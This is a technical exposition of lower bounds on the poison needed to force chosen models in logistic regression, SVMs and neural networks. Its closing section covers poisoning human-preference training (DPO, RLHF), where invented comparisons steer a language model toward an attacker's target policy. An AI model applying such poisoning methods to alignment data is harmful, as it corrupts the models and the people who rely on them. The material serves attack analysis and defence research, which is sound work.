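In robust statistics, the breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can make its output completely unreliable. One added point can make a least-squares slope arbitrarily large, so with N clean points the breakdown point of least squares is 1/(N + 1), which approaches zero as N grows. Reachability is a more detailed property because it concerns which particular outputs an attacker can produce. If x and y are unrestricted, one added point can produce any slope the attacker chooses.

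Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that adding a fixed number of outliers cannot make the parameters of logistic regression arbitrarily large, however extreme the outliers are. This contradicted an earlier claim in the statistics literature. The result applies to logistic regression without a penalty when the two classes overlap in the clean data, meaning that no linear classifier separates them.

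The proof compares each model's total loss with that of the model whose parameters are all 0. The zero model has a loss of ln 2 on every point, or (N + m)·ln 2 in total, wherever the outliers are. Because the classes overlap, every nonzero model misclassifies at least one clean point, and its loss on that point grows in proportion to the length of its parameter vector. Once the vector is long enough, the loss on that point alone exceeds (N + m)·ln 2, so training cannot return that model.

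Adding points can, however, drag the slopes towards zero, and Croux and colleagues showed that two outliers per slope are enough. For each feature, they place two points with opposite labels at the same location, far out along that feature's axis. A model with noticeable slopes will either get one of these points badly wrong or, if it places its decision boundary near all of them, get a clean point badly wrong. Either way, its total loss is higher than that of the zero model. The further out the points are, the closer the slopes come to zero. With 10 features and 1,000 clean points, this takes 20 outliers, or 2% of the mixed data.

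In practice, a single outlier can push the slopes of a logistic regression towards zero. Croux and colleagues fitted one to a medical dataset with 39 observations and two features, and got slopes of 5.2 and 4.6. They then added one positive point and moved it further and further into the region where the model predicts negative. Both slopes fell towards zero, and the model's accuracy dropped to nearly 50%.

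The gradient threshold τ shows the same asymmetry. It is 0 when the target is a scaled-down copy of the clean model, because scaling the target up would still lower the clean loss, which makes the inner product negative. It is positive when the target is a scaled-up copy. An attacker with unrestricted features can make a logistic model less confident with very little poison, but needs a minimum amount to make it more confident.

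This protection depends on the clean points staying in the dataset. Croux and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Andreas Christmann that the parameters can grow without limit once an attacker has replaced as many observations as there are in the overlap between the classes.

### More than two classes

A linear classifier with c classes has one parameter vector per class, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix Θ. The classifier computes a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class.

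The gradient is now a matrix too. Its entry for a feature and a class is the feature's value times the error in the probability of that class. The error is the probability minus 1 for the correct class and the probability itself for any other class. Multiplying this matrix entry by entry with Θ and summing the products gives the probability-weighted average score minus the score of the correct class.

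This number is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal scores and the correct class leads by 1 + W((c − 1)/e). Its value there is −W((c − 1)/e), so the threshold becomes

τ(c) = max{⟨Θ, G(clean)⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0}

where G(clean) is the average gradient matrix on the clean data. With two classes, the constant is again 0.2785. With 10 classes it is about 1.10, and with 200 it is about 3.15. For the same inner product, the proven minimum is therefore about 4 times lower with 10 classes than with two, and about 11 times lower with 200.

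Lu and colleagues use the two-class constant in their experiments even when there are 10 or 200 classes, because they find it predicts the results of their attack better. The thresholds they report for experiments with more than two classes are therefore not proven minimums. For example, they give 1.15 for one logistic regression target on the ten MNIST digits, but the theorem only proves a minimum of about 0.29.

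Even with unrestricted features, a poison ratio above τ(c) may not be enough when there are more than two classes. In Theorem 3 of Lu and colleagues, the exact condition is an equation between matrices with one entry for each pair of classes. The threshold τ(c) uses only the sum of the diagonal entries. If the clean data favour lower scores for one class and higher scores for another, these effects can cancel in the sum and make τ(c) equal to 0, even though the attacker has to overcome both.

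The poison also needs more variety than in the two-class case. The gradient matrix of a single point has rank 1, so all its columns are multiples of one vector. Lu (2025) points out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* that the poison set must contain at least as many distinct points as the rank of the clean gradient matrix, which can be as high as 9 with 10 classes.

Lu also suggests taking the inner product with ΘA instead of Θ, for any square matrix A, to get a higher minimum. Each choice of A gives another necessary condition. For instance, A can single out one class, so that opposite effects on different classes no longer cancel. This is similar to trying different rivals in the loss-comparison bound. Some choices of A give no minimum, though, because they put no limit on a single point's contribution.

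### Neural networks

Most neural network classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input x into a feature vector φ(x), which the last layer multiplies by Θ. If only the last layer is trained, the learner is a linear model with φ(x) in place of x, so τ(c) applies directly. The same is true of kernel methods, which use a fixed feature map.

When all layers train, the gradient on the mixed data must be zero for every layer. Theorem 4 of Lu and colleagues gives a lower bound that uses only the last layer's gradient. Because that gradient must be zero, the poison ratio must be at least τ(c), with features computed by the target network.

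A ratio above τ(c) does not guarantee that poison can produce the network. The same poison must also cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, which usually contain most of the parameters. The attacker can only choose inputs, not features, and there may be no input that produces the features needed to cancel the last layer's gradient. For example, if the features come from a function that never returns negative values, no poisoned point can have a negative feature.

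Xu and colleagues use τ(c) to predict how hard it is to make a network misclassify a particular CIFAR-10 image. For each image and wrong class, they take one gradient step from the clean network, just large enough to change the prediction to that class, and compute τ(c) for the resulting network. An attacker could cause the same misclassification with a different network, so this value indicates difficulty but does not set a minimum poison ratio for the attack. Their printed formula has W(c − 1/e) instead of W((c − 1)/e), apparently a misprint, because with two classes it would give a constant of 0.76 instead of 0.2785.

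A zero gradient still does not guarantee a minimum in a network. It may occur at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. One example is a tiny network that predicts y as u·v·x, with parameters u and v and the squared loss. At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero on every dataset, so this model counts as reachable without any poison. But on clean data with y = x, it is a saddle point, and gradient descent from almost any starting point ends at a model with u·v = 1.

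Even if the target is a true local minimum on the mixed data, training may settle in a different one, depending on the initial parameters, the order of the data and the step size. Lu and colleagues accept this limitation in their replies to reviewers. They argue that an exact criterion for non-convex models would be too hard to compute.

The lower bound assumes that training continues until the gradient is zero, but in practice training often stops earlier. If the average gradient on the mixed data still has a positive inner product r with the target's last layer, the minimum ratio falls to (⟨Θ, G(clean)⟩ − r) / (W((c − 1)/e) + r). With two classes and an original minimum ratio of 1, an r of 0.05 lowers the minimum to about 0.7.

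## Which targets can no amount of poison reach?

An attacker with enough poison points can reach a target with a high minimum poison ratio, but other targets are unreachable at any ratio. This difference appears even in a regression with one parameter.

Suppose a learner fits y = wx by least squares, where every x is 1 or −1 and every y lies between −1 and 1. The fitted slope w is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². Since every x² is 1, w is the average of xy, which always lies between −1 and 1. An attacker therefore cannot produce a slope of −2, even by choosing the whole training set.

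Suppose there are 100 clean points with y = x, so xy = 1 for each. The attacker does best with points where xy = −1, and m of these bring the slope to (100 − m)/(100 + m). A slope of −0.9 takes 1,900 poison points, and a slope of −0.99 takes 19,900. No finite number produces a slope of exactly −1, because the clean points keep the average of xy above −1.

These limits depend on the feasible set. When x could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, as in the previous section, a slope of −1 took 800 points. A slope of −2 could also be reached, with 2,400 points, because the attacker could use points such as (0.25, −1), which lie on a steeper line.

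### Two equivalent proofs

We can use gradients as one way to prove that the target −2 is unreachable. At w = −2, the gradient of a feasible point is −2 − xy, which lies between −3 and −1. The average of such gradients cannot be zero, so no dataset satisfies the optimality condition.

The other way to show that a target is unreachable is to find another model with a lower loss at every feasible point. Here, a slope of −1 has a loss at least 0.5 lower than a slope of −2 at every such point. Its total loss is therefore lower on every dataset, so training never returns −2. In the loss-comparison bound, this is the case where the denominator is negative.

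With a penalty, each point's gradient includes C·∇R(w), and the rival must have a lower sum of loss and penalty at every feasible point. If the learner is convex and the feasible set is closed and bounded and contains the clean points, then either both proofs work or neither does.

- Suppose a rival is better at every feasible point. By convexity, moving from the target towards the rival immediately lowers the loss plus penalty at each of these points. Every gradient therefore has a negative inner product with that direction, and so does every average of gradients, which means that no average can be zero.
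- Suppose instead that zero lies outside the set of average gradients. Let v be the member of this set closest to zero. Every gradient then has an inner product of at least ‖v‖² with v, so a small enough step from the target in the direction −v lowers the loss plus penalty everywhere. The model at the end of that step is the rival.

The same argument is standard in multi-objective optimisation, which tries to lower several functions at once. In data poisoning, these functions are the losses on each feasible point. Liu and Vicente (2019), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, use −v as the direction for each step of training. The same rule holds for convex losses with kinks, such as the hinge loss. *A dynamic gradient approach to Pareto optimization with nonsmooth convex objective functions* (2014) explains this for a finite number of functions.

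### Attainable models

Suya and colleagues call a model attainable if some training set makes it the minimiser of the average loss plus penalty. The definition does not depend on the clean data, so an attainable model may still be unreachable when the training set must also include clean points. In the example, a slope of −2 is not attainable. A slope of −1 is attainable, because a dataset with xy = −1 at every point produces it, but it is unreachable once the 100 clean points are present.

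An attacker can still get close to such a model. Suya and colleagues prove that their attack gets arbitrarily close to any attainable target as it adds poison points, provided that the loss and penalty are convex and at least one of them is strongly convex (curved everywhere by at least a fixed amount). In the example, the slope likewise approaches −1 without reaching it.

They also remark that if a model is attainable, no other model can have a lower loss at every point. This can fail when training includes a penalty. If the only feasible point is x = 1 with a positive label, penalised logistic regression returns some finite slope, although every larger slope has a lower loss at that point. The remark becomes true if we add the penalty to each model's loss, as in the proof of the loss-comparison bound.

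Lu and colleagues state the corresponding condition in terms of gradients. No training set yields a target if the average gradient at that target is nonzero for every possible dataset, including those with points not allowed as poison.

### Limits on labels and features

In the regression example, the limit on y was essential, because a large enough label would have made any slope reachable. Classification labels are always limited to +1 and −1, but that limit does not by itself make logistic targets unreachable. At any nonzero input x, the two labels give nonzero logistic gradients that point in opposite directions along x. If the feasible inputs vary in every direction, an attacker who can use both labels can therefore cancel any clean gradient with enough poison. Without a penalty, tight limits on the features can greatly increase the amount of poison needed to reach a logistic target,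 but they do not make it unreachable.

This changes if the attacker cannot choose the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls only the features, and someone else labels each point correctly. Suppose that a classifier θ* gives every feasible point its correct label. With a penalty of (C/2)‖w‖² and no separate bias, the optimality condition for logistic regression is

C·w = average of y·x / (1 + exp(y·wᵀx))

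The average is over all the training points. θ* labels each point correctly, so each y·x has a positive inner product with θ*. The factors 1/(1 + exp(y·wᵀx)) are also positive, so w must have a positive inner product with θ* too. This attacker cannot produce −θ*, which gets every prediction wrong, or any other target whose inner product with θ* is zero or negative. Other targets with poor accuracy may still be reachable.

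### A penalty limits the length of the parameter vector

Regularisation rules out some targets even for an attacker with unrestricted features and labels. Take the penalty (C/2)‖w‖², added to the average loss, in a learner with no separate bias. At the trained model, the average gradient of the loss plus C·w is zero. Taking the inner product with w gives

average of t·l′(t, y) + C‖w‖² = 0

where t is the score and l′ the slope of the loss, as before. The lowest contribution that one point can make to this average is −0.2785 for the logistic loss and −1 for the hinge loss, so every trained model satisfies

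- ‖w‖² ≤ 0.2785/C for logistic regression
- ‖w‖² ≤ 1/C for an SVM

whatever the data. At C = 0.1, the largest possible lengths are 1.67 and 3.16. The same calculation covers penalised regression with labels between −Y and Y, where the lowest contribution is −Y²/4 and the length is at most Y/(2√C). With Y = 1 and C = 0.1, this is 1.58. If the labels have no limit, neither does the length.

The caps are exact if the features are unrestricted. For an SVM target w of length 1/√C, training on the single point x = C·w with a positive label returns w. For a logistic regression target w at its cap, training on a single positive point along w with a margin of 1.28 also returns w. Limits on the features can lower the caps. At C = 1, the logistic cap is 0.53, but it falls to about 0.40 if no input is longer than 1.

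An unpenalised bias has no cap itself and leaves the caps on the other parameters unchanged. Its optimality condition makes the average of l′ zero, so including the bias in the score t adds nothing to the average of t·l′.

Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro (2007), in *Pegasos*, used a duality theorem to derive the SVM cap of 1/√C on the length of the parameter vector. Their training algorithm scales the vector back to that length whenever a step makes it longer. Suya and colleagues use a looser cap of √(2/C). The tighter cap halves R* in their corollary about models close to the target, but the corollary still proves nothing about the three SVM targets in their main experiments on MNIST 1–7.

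A length cap does not by itself protect accuracy, because an attacker can shrink all of a target's parameters, including any bias, by the same factor without changing its predictions.

### The cost of approaching the cap

Below the cap, the minimum ratio from the previous section still applies to a logistic target. As a number of points, it is

m ≥ N(⟨w, g⟩ + C‖w‖²) / (0.2785 − C‖w‖²)

where g is the clean gradient without the penalty. Because training averages the loss, each added point also raises the total weight of the penalty, which uses up C‖w‖² of the 0.2785 that the point can contribute. As the target approaches the cap, almost nothing is left to overcome the clean data, and the minimum grows without limit.

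Suppose a clean dataset has 1,000 points, all at x = 1, half of them positive and half negative. Logistic regression without a bias term fits a slope of 0. The table gives the minimum number of poison points needed to reach larger slopes when their x values are unlimited. The middle column adds a penalty with a fixed weight of 100 to the total loss, which on the clean data alone is equivalent to a penalty of weight 0.1 on the average loss.

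| Target slope | No penalty | Penalty of weight 100 on the total loss | Penalty of weight 0.1 on the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 830 | 1,189 | 1,856 |
| 1.50 | 1,711 | 2,519 | 13,119 |
| 1.60 | 1,908 | 2,828 | 35,044 |
| 1.66 | 2,029 | 3,018 | about 289,000 |
| 1.70 | 2,110 | 3,148 | Impossible |

These minimums are exact, because with a single parameter, copies of one suitably placed point achieve them.

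The hinge loss gives the same kind of growth, with 1 in place of 0.2785. Suya and colleagues' convergence guarantee also weakens near the SVM cap. It bounds the distance to the target after T added points by a quantity inversely proportional to T·γ. They show that γ is at least 1 − C‖w‖² if the features are unrestricted. This lower bound is 0.75 when ‖w‖ is half its maximum, about 0.1 at 95% of the maximum, and zero at the cap.

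### Penalising the total loss

If training adds the penalty once to the total loss, its weight stays fixed as the attacker adds points. The minimum number of poison points for a logistic target is then the sum of the clean gradient along w and the penalty term, divided by 0.2785. Longer targets need more points, roughly in proportion to the square of their length once the penalty dominates, but no length is impossible. In the example, a slope of 10 takes about 54,000 points. A target that is impossible under the other form of the penalty can therefore be reachable under this one with enough points.

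Liu and Zhu use this form in their work on the teaching dimension. A target's teaching dimension is the size of the smallest training set from which a learner that starts with no data returns only that target. The dimension is infinite if no such set exists.

Whether the teaching dimension is infinite depends on the learner as well as the target. Liu and Zhu give the example of a threshold on a line, with negative points below it and positive points above it. If the learner keeps every threshold that agrees with the data, the teaching dimension is infinite for every target, because any finite training set leaves an interval of candidates. An SVM picks the threshold halfway between the two classes, so it needs only two points, one on each side of the target at equal distances.

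The point counts given earlier for learners without a bias are teaching dimensions. With a penalty weight of c, they are c‖θ‖² for an SVM and c‖θ‖²/0.2785 for logistic regression, both rounded up. For learners with an unpenalised bias, Liu and Zhu determine the teaching dimension to within one point. The teaching dimension is finite in all these cases.

The same formulas give the length caps when training averages the loss. Averaging the loss over n points with a penalty of weight C is the same as summing it with a penalty of weight n·C, so the SVM condition n ≥ c‖θ‖² becomes n ≥ n·C‖θ‖². The n cancels, leaving ‖θ‖² ≤ 1/C. Adding points therefore doesn't help, and the teaching dimension of a nonzero target is 1 up to the cap and infinite beyond it.

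Liu and Zhu suggest the teaching dimension as a measure of how difficult a poisoning attack is. But it counts all the training points, and an attacker starts with N clean ones. If the teaching dimension is 100 and there are 60 clean points, the attacker must add at least 40. With 1,000 clean points, the teaching dimension gives no minimum, even though these points may pull the model strongly away from the target.

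### Losses that ignore correct predictions

Some loss functions make targets unreachable without any penalty or limit on the features. Lu and colleagues construct an example from the perceptron loss, max(0, −s), where s is the margin. Their smoothed version is

- 0 if s ≥ 0
- exp(1/s) if −1/2 ≤ s < 0
- −(4s + 1)·exp(−2) if s < −1/2

No point makes a negative contribution to the inner product of w with the gradient. A correctly classified point contributes zero, because its loss and gradient are zero however small its margin. A misclassified point contributes a positive amount, because shrinking w would reduce its loss.

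If the target misclassifies even one clean point, ⟨w, g⟩ is positive and no poison can cancel it, so the target is unreachable at any finite ratio. If the target classifies every clean point correctly, the clean gradient is zero. The attacker can then add any number of correctly classified points and the gradient stays zero, so the target is reachable at every ratio.

This loss would be a poor choice in practice. The all-zero model has zero loss on every point, so it minimises the loss on any dataset, including one where another model classifies everything correctly. Lu and colleagues note that the loss is not calibrated, which means, roughly, that minimising its expected value need not lead to predicting the more likely label. A convex margin loss is calibrated exactly when its slope at margin 0 exists and is negative, and here the slope is zero.

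At margin 0, the logistic loss has a slope of −1/2 and the hinge loss has a slope of −1. Both losses keep falling just above 0, so a point that the target classifies correctly by a small margin makes a negative contribution. Enough such points can balance the clean data, so with unrestricted features and no penalty, every nonzero target is reachable at some finite ratio.

Restricting the features can bring the problem back for the hinge loss, because correct predictions with a margin above 1 also contribute nothing. Suppose every x is 1 or −1, the learner is an SVM with no bias or penalty, and the target slope is 2. Every margin is then 2 or −2, and no feasible point makes a negative contribution. A single mislabelled clean point, such as x = 1 with a negative label, makes the target unreachable however much poison is added. If the attacker could also use x = 0.5, where the target's margin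 is exactly 1, three positive points there would outweigh that clean point and produce a slope of 2.

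## How can a lower bound show that an attack is close to optimal?

If an attack produces a model with m poison points and a proof shows that at least b are needed, the smallest possible number lies between b and m. The attack therefore uses at most m/b times as many points as necessary. With m = 120 and b = 100, it uses at most 20 more points than necessary. If b were only 10, the excess could be anywhere from 0 to 110 points.

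Comparing an attack's poison count with a lower bound only works if both are for the same model, clean set, learner and feasible set. In practice the model is the difficult one to match, because attacks usually stop near their target model without reaching it.

### The greedy attack and its rivals

Suya and colleagues' attack builds a poison set one point at a time. At each step, it trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, then adds the feasible point where this model's loss exceeds the target's by the most. It stops once this largest loss difference falls below a chosen tolerance. Every model trained during the attack can serve as a rival in the loss-comparison bound, and the search for the next point already gives the largest loss difference, which is the part of the denominator that is hard to compute. But because the attack stops early, its m points produce a model slightly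 different from the target, and a lower bound for the target would not apply to that model. Suya and colleagues therefore run the attack again with the induced model as the new target. They compute the bound at every step of this second run and report the highest value as b. The points added in the second run do not count towards m.

### Results for linear SVMs

The Adult targets misclassify one group of low-income people as high-income. The MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish targets aim at a given overall test error.

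| Dataset and tolerance | Target | Points used | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 0.01 | Group 0 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 1.12 |
| | Group 1 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 1.15 |
| | Group 2 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 1.16 |
| MNIST 1–7, 0.1 | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 1.99 |
| | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 1.42 |
| | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 1.26 |
| Dogfish, 2.0 | 10% error | 32 | 15 | 2.13 |
| | 20% error | 89 | 45 | 1.98 |
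| | 30% error | 169 | 83 | 2.04 |

On the Adult data, the attack uses at most 16% more poisoning points than the minimum. For group 0, it uses 1,866 points, and an optimal attack could use at most 199 fewer, so Suya and colleagues reasonably call their attack nearly optimal there. On Dogfish and for the 5% target on MNIST 1–7, an attack with about half as many points might exist.

The lower bounds apply only to the exact models that the attack induced. Another model within the same tolerance of the original target might require fewer poisoning points, so even the Adult results do not prove that the attack is nearly optimal for getting within 0.01 of the target. This matters more on Dogfish, where the tolerance of 2.0 allows the induced model's loss to exceed the target's by twice the hinge loss of a point on the decision boundary. A stricter tolerance would induce a different model and change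 both the attack's poison count and the lower bound.

A low ratio also does not mean that an attack achieved what the attacker wanted, because the attack may have efficiently produced a model other than the target. Suya and colleagues computed bounds for the models that the earlier attack by Koh and colleagues induced on MNIST 1–7 with the same numbers of points. The bounds were 856, 4,058 and 5,031, which give ratios of 2.03, 1.34 and 1.23. By this measure, the earlier attack did slightly better than the greedy one on the two harder targets. But in the plot of distance to the 10% target, the greedy attack approached the target steadily and the earlier one did not.

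Suya and colleagues also attacked logistic regression, but it has no entries in the table because their search for the largest logistic loss difference does not give a valid lower bound.

### With enough rivals, the bound is exact

A ratio of 2 could come from a wasteful attack or a weak lower bound. To tell which, it helps to know how high the bound could go if we could try every rival. For convex losses, the highest bound over all rivals reaches the smallest weight of poison that works, even though each bound uses only one rival.

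Suppose rivals a and b each lead the target by 1 on clean data, and the attacker has two useful points, P and Q. A copy of P removes 1 from a's lead and nothing from b's, and Q does the reverse. Each rival alone gives a lower bound of 1, but the attacker needs two points, one P and one Q.

| | Rival a | Rival b | Midpoint of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead on clean data | 1 | 1 | At least 1 |
| Removed by one copy of P | 1 | 0 | At most 1/2 |
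| Removed by one copy of Q | 0 | 1 | At most 1/2 |
| Bound | 1 | 1 | At least 2 |

The model halfway between the rivals a and b combines their two separate obstacles into one and recovers the true minimum. By convexity, its loss at any point is at most the average of theirs, so its lead is at least 1 and neither P nor Q can remove more than half of that lead.

The general proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory. Let d(θ, z) be the amount by which the rival θ's loss plus penalty exceeds the target's at the point z. In the loss-comparison bound A/B, the denominator B(θ) is the largest value of d(θ, z) over the feasible points, and the numerator A(θ) is minus the sum of d(θ, z) over the clean points. Suppose the attacker adds poison of total weight M, spread over the feasible points according to a distribution ν. The rival's objective on the mixed data, multiplied by N + M, then exceeds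 the target's by

M × (average of d(θ, z) over ν) − A(θ)

The target is a minimiser if this is at least 0 for every θ.

We can treat this as a game in which the attacker chooses ν to make the expression large and an opponent chooses θ to make it small. If the attacker moves first, the outcome is at most 0, because the opponent can always choose the target. The weight M is enough exactly when the attacker can guarantee an outcome of 0.

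If the opponent moves first, the attacker can tailor the poison to that one rival and will put all of it at the point where d(θ, z) is largest. The opponent then faces M·B(θ) − A(θ). Moving second can only help the attacker, so in general the attacker may do better in this version than in the real problem. The minimax theorem says that the order makes no difference if three conditions hold:

- The expression is linear in ν, which is true because it contains an average over ν.
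- It is convex in θ, which is true because the loss and the penalty are convex and the target's own loss is a constant.
- The possible choices of ν form a compact convex set, and the expression is continuous in ν. This is true if the feasible set is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous. The feasible set itself need not be convex, so whole-number features are allowed.

A weight of M is therefore sufficient if and only if M·B(θ) ≥ A(θ) for every rival. When B(θ) is positive, this means M ≥ A(θ)/B(θ), so the smallest sufficient weight is the supremum of the loss-comparison bound over all rivals (or zero, if training on the clean data already returns the target).

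The proof also needs the feasible set to contain the clean points, to handle rivals for which B(θ) is not positive. Then d(θ, z) is at most B(θ) for every clean point, so A(θ) is at least −N·B(θ). If B(θ) is negative, A(θ) is positive, and no amount of poison can make the target beat the rival. If B(θ) is zero, the rival either makes the target unreachable or places no restriction on the attacker. Without this assumption, some rivals could do worse than the target on clean data but better once the attacker adds too much poison, so M would have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

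### What a gap can mean

For a convex learner that meets these conditions, a gap between m and b can have only three sources: the attack uses more points than necessary, the search missed the best rivals, or reaching the target takes more poison with whole points than with fractional weights. More than one may contribute.

A greedy attack may waste points. It chooses its early points to beat early models, which may be quite different from the last models it has to beat, and it never removes a point. Other attacks waste many more. The MNIST 1–7 targets came from an attack that adds copies of clean points with flipped labels. It used 6,510, 8,648 and 10,825 points, while the greedy attack came within 0.1 of the same models with 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192.

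Suya and colleagues suspect that waste also explains the gaps in their results on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish. The bound peaked in the middle of the second run and then fell, so running the attack longer would not have raised it, and they infer that the bound may already be tight. This inference is weak because a peak among the models along one path does not rule out a better rival elsewhere, and the attack is designed to approach the target, not to find strong rivals.

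One can also look for better rivals with little extra computation. When the loss is convex, moving a rival in a straight line towards the target never lowers its bound, so one could move the best rival from the middle of the run closer to the target. The late models in the run were also closer to the target but gave smaller bounds, so they must have approached it from a less useful direction. Averages of several models from the run are also worth trying, since an average can combine obstacles, as the midpoint of a and b did.

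Rounding to whole points can leave a gap between the lower bound and the attack even when the attack and the rival are both the best possible. Liu and Zhu give an example that can be checked by hand, in which an SVM with an unpenalised bias starts with no data. When the penalty weight times the squared length of the target is 3, their lower bound is three points, but their construction uses four, two from each class. With fractional weights, 1.5 copies of a positive point and 1.5 of a negative one produce the target, for a total of 3.

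Three whole points are not enough. Under the hinge loss, each point pulls on the bias with a strength between 0 and 1, and the positive and negative pulls must balance. With two points in one class and one in the other, the single point limits the pull on each side to 1. The three points therefore contribute at most 2 of the 3 needed to overcome the penalty. The minimum is four, so the construction is optimal and the lower bound is one too low.

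Koh and colleagues showed that two distinct points, one from each class, can often replace a whole poison set against an SVM. Only two weights then need rounding, which probably changes the number of poison points very little. A point or two would not noticeably change the ratios on Adult, but in the first Dogfish row, one point is 7% of the lower bound.

Work on label flipping makes the same distinction between whole and fractional changes. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) looks for lower and upper bounds on the cost of making a language model's training data teach a chosen reward function. It defines a practical cost, which counts flipped labels, and an ideal cost, which adds up changes in the probability of each label and so allows a label to change by a fraction.

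### An attack or a proof from one calculation

Lu and colleagues describe an algorithm that works with fractional weights directly. It fixes the poison ratio ε and looks for the poison distribution that minimizes the norm of the mixed data's gradient at the target model. This problem is convex because the gradient is linear in the weights. At each step, the algorithm finds the feasible point whose gradient most opposes the current gradient of the mixed data, and shifts some weight to that point. After t steps, the poison contains at most t + 1 distinct points.

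If the remaining gradient shrinks to zero, the algorithm has found an attack at that ratio. If the shortest possible remainder is a nonzero vector r, then r gives a proof that no attack exists at that ratio. As in the proof for targets that are unreachable at any ratio, a small enough step from the target in the direction −r lowers the loss on the mixed data, whatever poison the attacker adds.

In the three-point example from the earlier sections, the clean gradient at the target is 2/5 in the bias entry and 0 in the slope entry. One positive point at x = 0 reduces the bias entry by 1/5, the largest reduction any single point can make. This leaves 1/5 in the bias entry, so the rivals to try are those with a slightly lower bias.

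Repeating this at several ratios would close the gap between b and m for smooth convex losses, apart from rounding. In practice this is hard, because each step has to find the best feasible point, and Lu and colleagues note that this search is often non-convex. The attacker also has to turn the weights into whole points, which is why Lu and colleagues use a different method in their main experiments. That method fixes the number of poisoned points, gives them equal weight and adjusts their features. It can stall at a nonzero gradient even when a better poison set exists, so a stalled run doesn't prove that there isn't one.

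### How the two bounds join

The remainder r shows how the loss-comparison bound and the gradient threshold are related. Take a rival that differs from the target by a tiny step in the direction −v. On clean data, its lead over the target is the step size times N⟨v, g(clean)⟩, where g(clean) is the average clean gradient. The most that one poisoned point can remove is the step size times the largest value of −⟨v, ∇ℓ⟩ over the feasible points. The step size cancels, leaving

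N⟨v, g(clean)⟩ / (largest value of −⟨v, ∇ℓ⟩)

For a rival extremely close to the target in direction v, the bound is N times the minimum ratio that the gradient method gives for v. If there is a penalty, the gradients include its contribution. For a convex loss, moving a rival straight towards the target never lowers its bound, so it is enough to consider rivals that are extremely close. The best rival and the best direction therefore give the same minimum.

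The threshold τ corresponds to a special case of the formula. When the features are unrestricted and v is the target w itself, the rival is w shrunk slightly towards zero, and the formula gives Nτ.

In the three-point example, shrinking the target means lowering its bias. For a tiny step, the lead per unit of bias is 2/5 and each positive point removes 1/5, which is why the bound approaches exactly 2 as the rival nears the target. The known two-point attack is therefore optimal even if points may carry fractional weights. (The feasible set here is unbounded, so the minimax theorem does not guarantee this result, but the direct calculation does.)

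Computing τ requires no search over feasible points, so it can also supply the missing bounds for logistic regression. One run by Suya and colleagues used 756 points against logistic regression on MNIST 1–7, which has 13,007 clean points. Judging that run would require computing ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ at the induced model. If this value were 0.01, for example, the lower bound Nτ would be about 467, and the attack would have used at most about 1.6 times the minimum number of points. Including the penalty would raise the lower bound.

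### Using the threshold to look for waste

Lu and colleagues suggest a similar test for attacks that never had a target model, which is to compare the threshold of the model that the poison produced with the ratio that the attack used. They computed thresholds for three MNIST models produced by TGDA, an earlier attack of theirs that searches directly for damaging data. TGDA used as many poisoned points as clean ones, a ratio of 1.

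The reported threshold for the logistic regression model is 2.33, although TGDA had produced the model at a ratio of 1. The threshold was calculated with the constant for two classes, and using the constant for ten classes gives a proven minimum of 0.59.

| Model | Ratio used | Reported threshold | Proven minimum | Ratio used ÷ proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 2.33 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
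| Fully connected network | 1 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Convolutional network | 1 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 8.1 |

For logistic regression, TGDA used at most 1.7 times the necessary amount of poison. The larger ratios for the neural networks are only weak evidence that the attack used more poison than necessary, because their lower bounds are based on the last layer alone.

Lu and colleagues then tried to produce the same models with their gradient-cancelling attack. At a ratio of 1, TGDA had reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by 8.97 percentage points. The new attack reduced it by only 5.53 points at the same ratio, and by 8.35 points at a ratio of 2.33. Since a ratio of 1 had been enough for TGDA, the shortfall came from the new attack and not from a limit on poisoning. One possible reason is that the new attack started from a random sample of clean points and changed their features but not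 their labels.

### Bounds from both sides in preference learning

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to models that learn from human preferences. The attacker adds invented comparisons between pairs of outputs so that the learner adopts a policy within a set distance of a target policy. A policy here is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The paper proves lower and upper bounds on the number of comparisons needed under direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains a policy to earn high reward.

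The condition that the learned policy must be close to the target is hard to work with, so for DPO Nika and colleagues replace it with a simpler one. A loose version of the simpler condition accepts every successful attack and possibly some unsuccessful ones, so its minimum poison count is a lower bound on the true minimum. A strict version accepts only successful attacks, so its minimum is an upper bound. Some of the gap between the two bounds can come from this substitution, even if both versions can be solved exactly.

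The gap disappears in the special case where there are no honest comparisons, the policy is log-linear, and the attacker wants the exact target parameters. DPO is then a logistic regression whose penalty depends on the distance between the learned parameters and those of a reference policy, usually the model before this training. Liu and Zhu's formula for logistic regression gives the exact minimum number of comparisons, with the target's distance from the reference parameters in place of its length. Doubling this distance quadruples the minimum, apart from rounding.

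Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy under attack than RLHF does, and that this tendency is stronger the further the target is from the reference. Their upper bounds assume that the attacker can find a pair of outputs with any desired difference in features. If real text cannot provide such pairs, the lower bounds still hold, but the attack may need more comparisons than the upper bounds give.

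### Non-convex models

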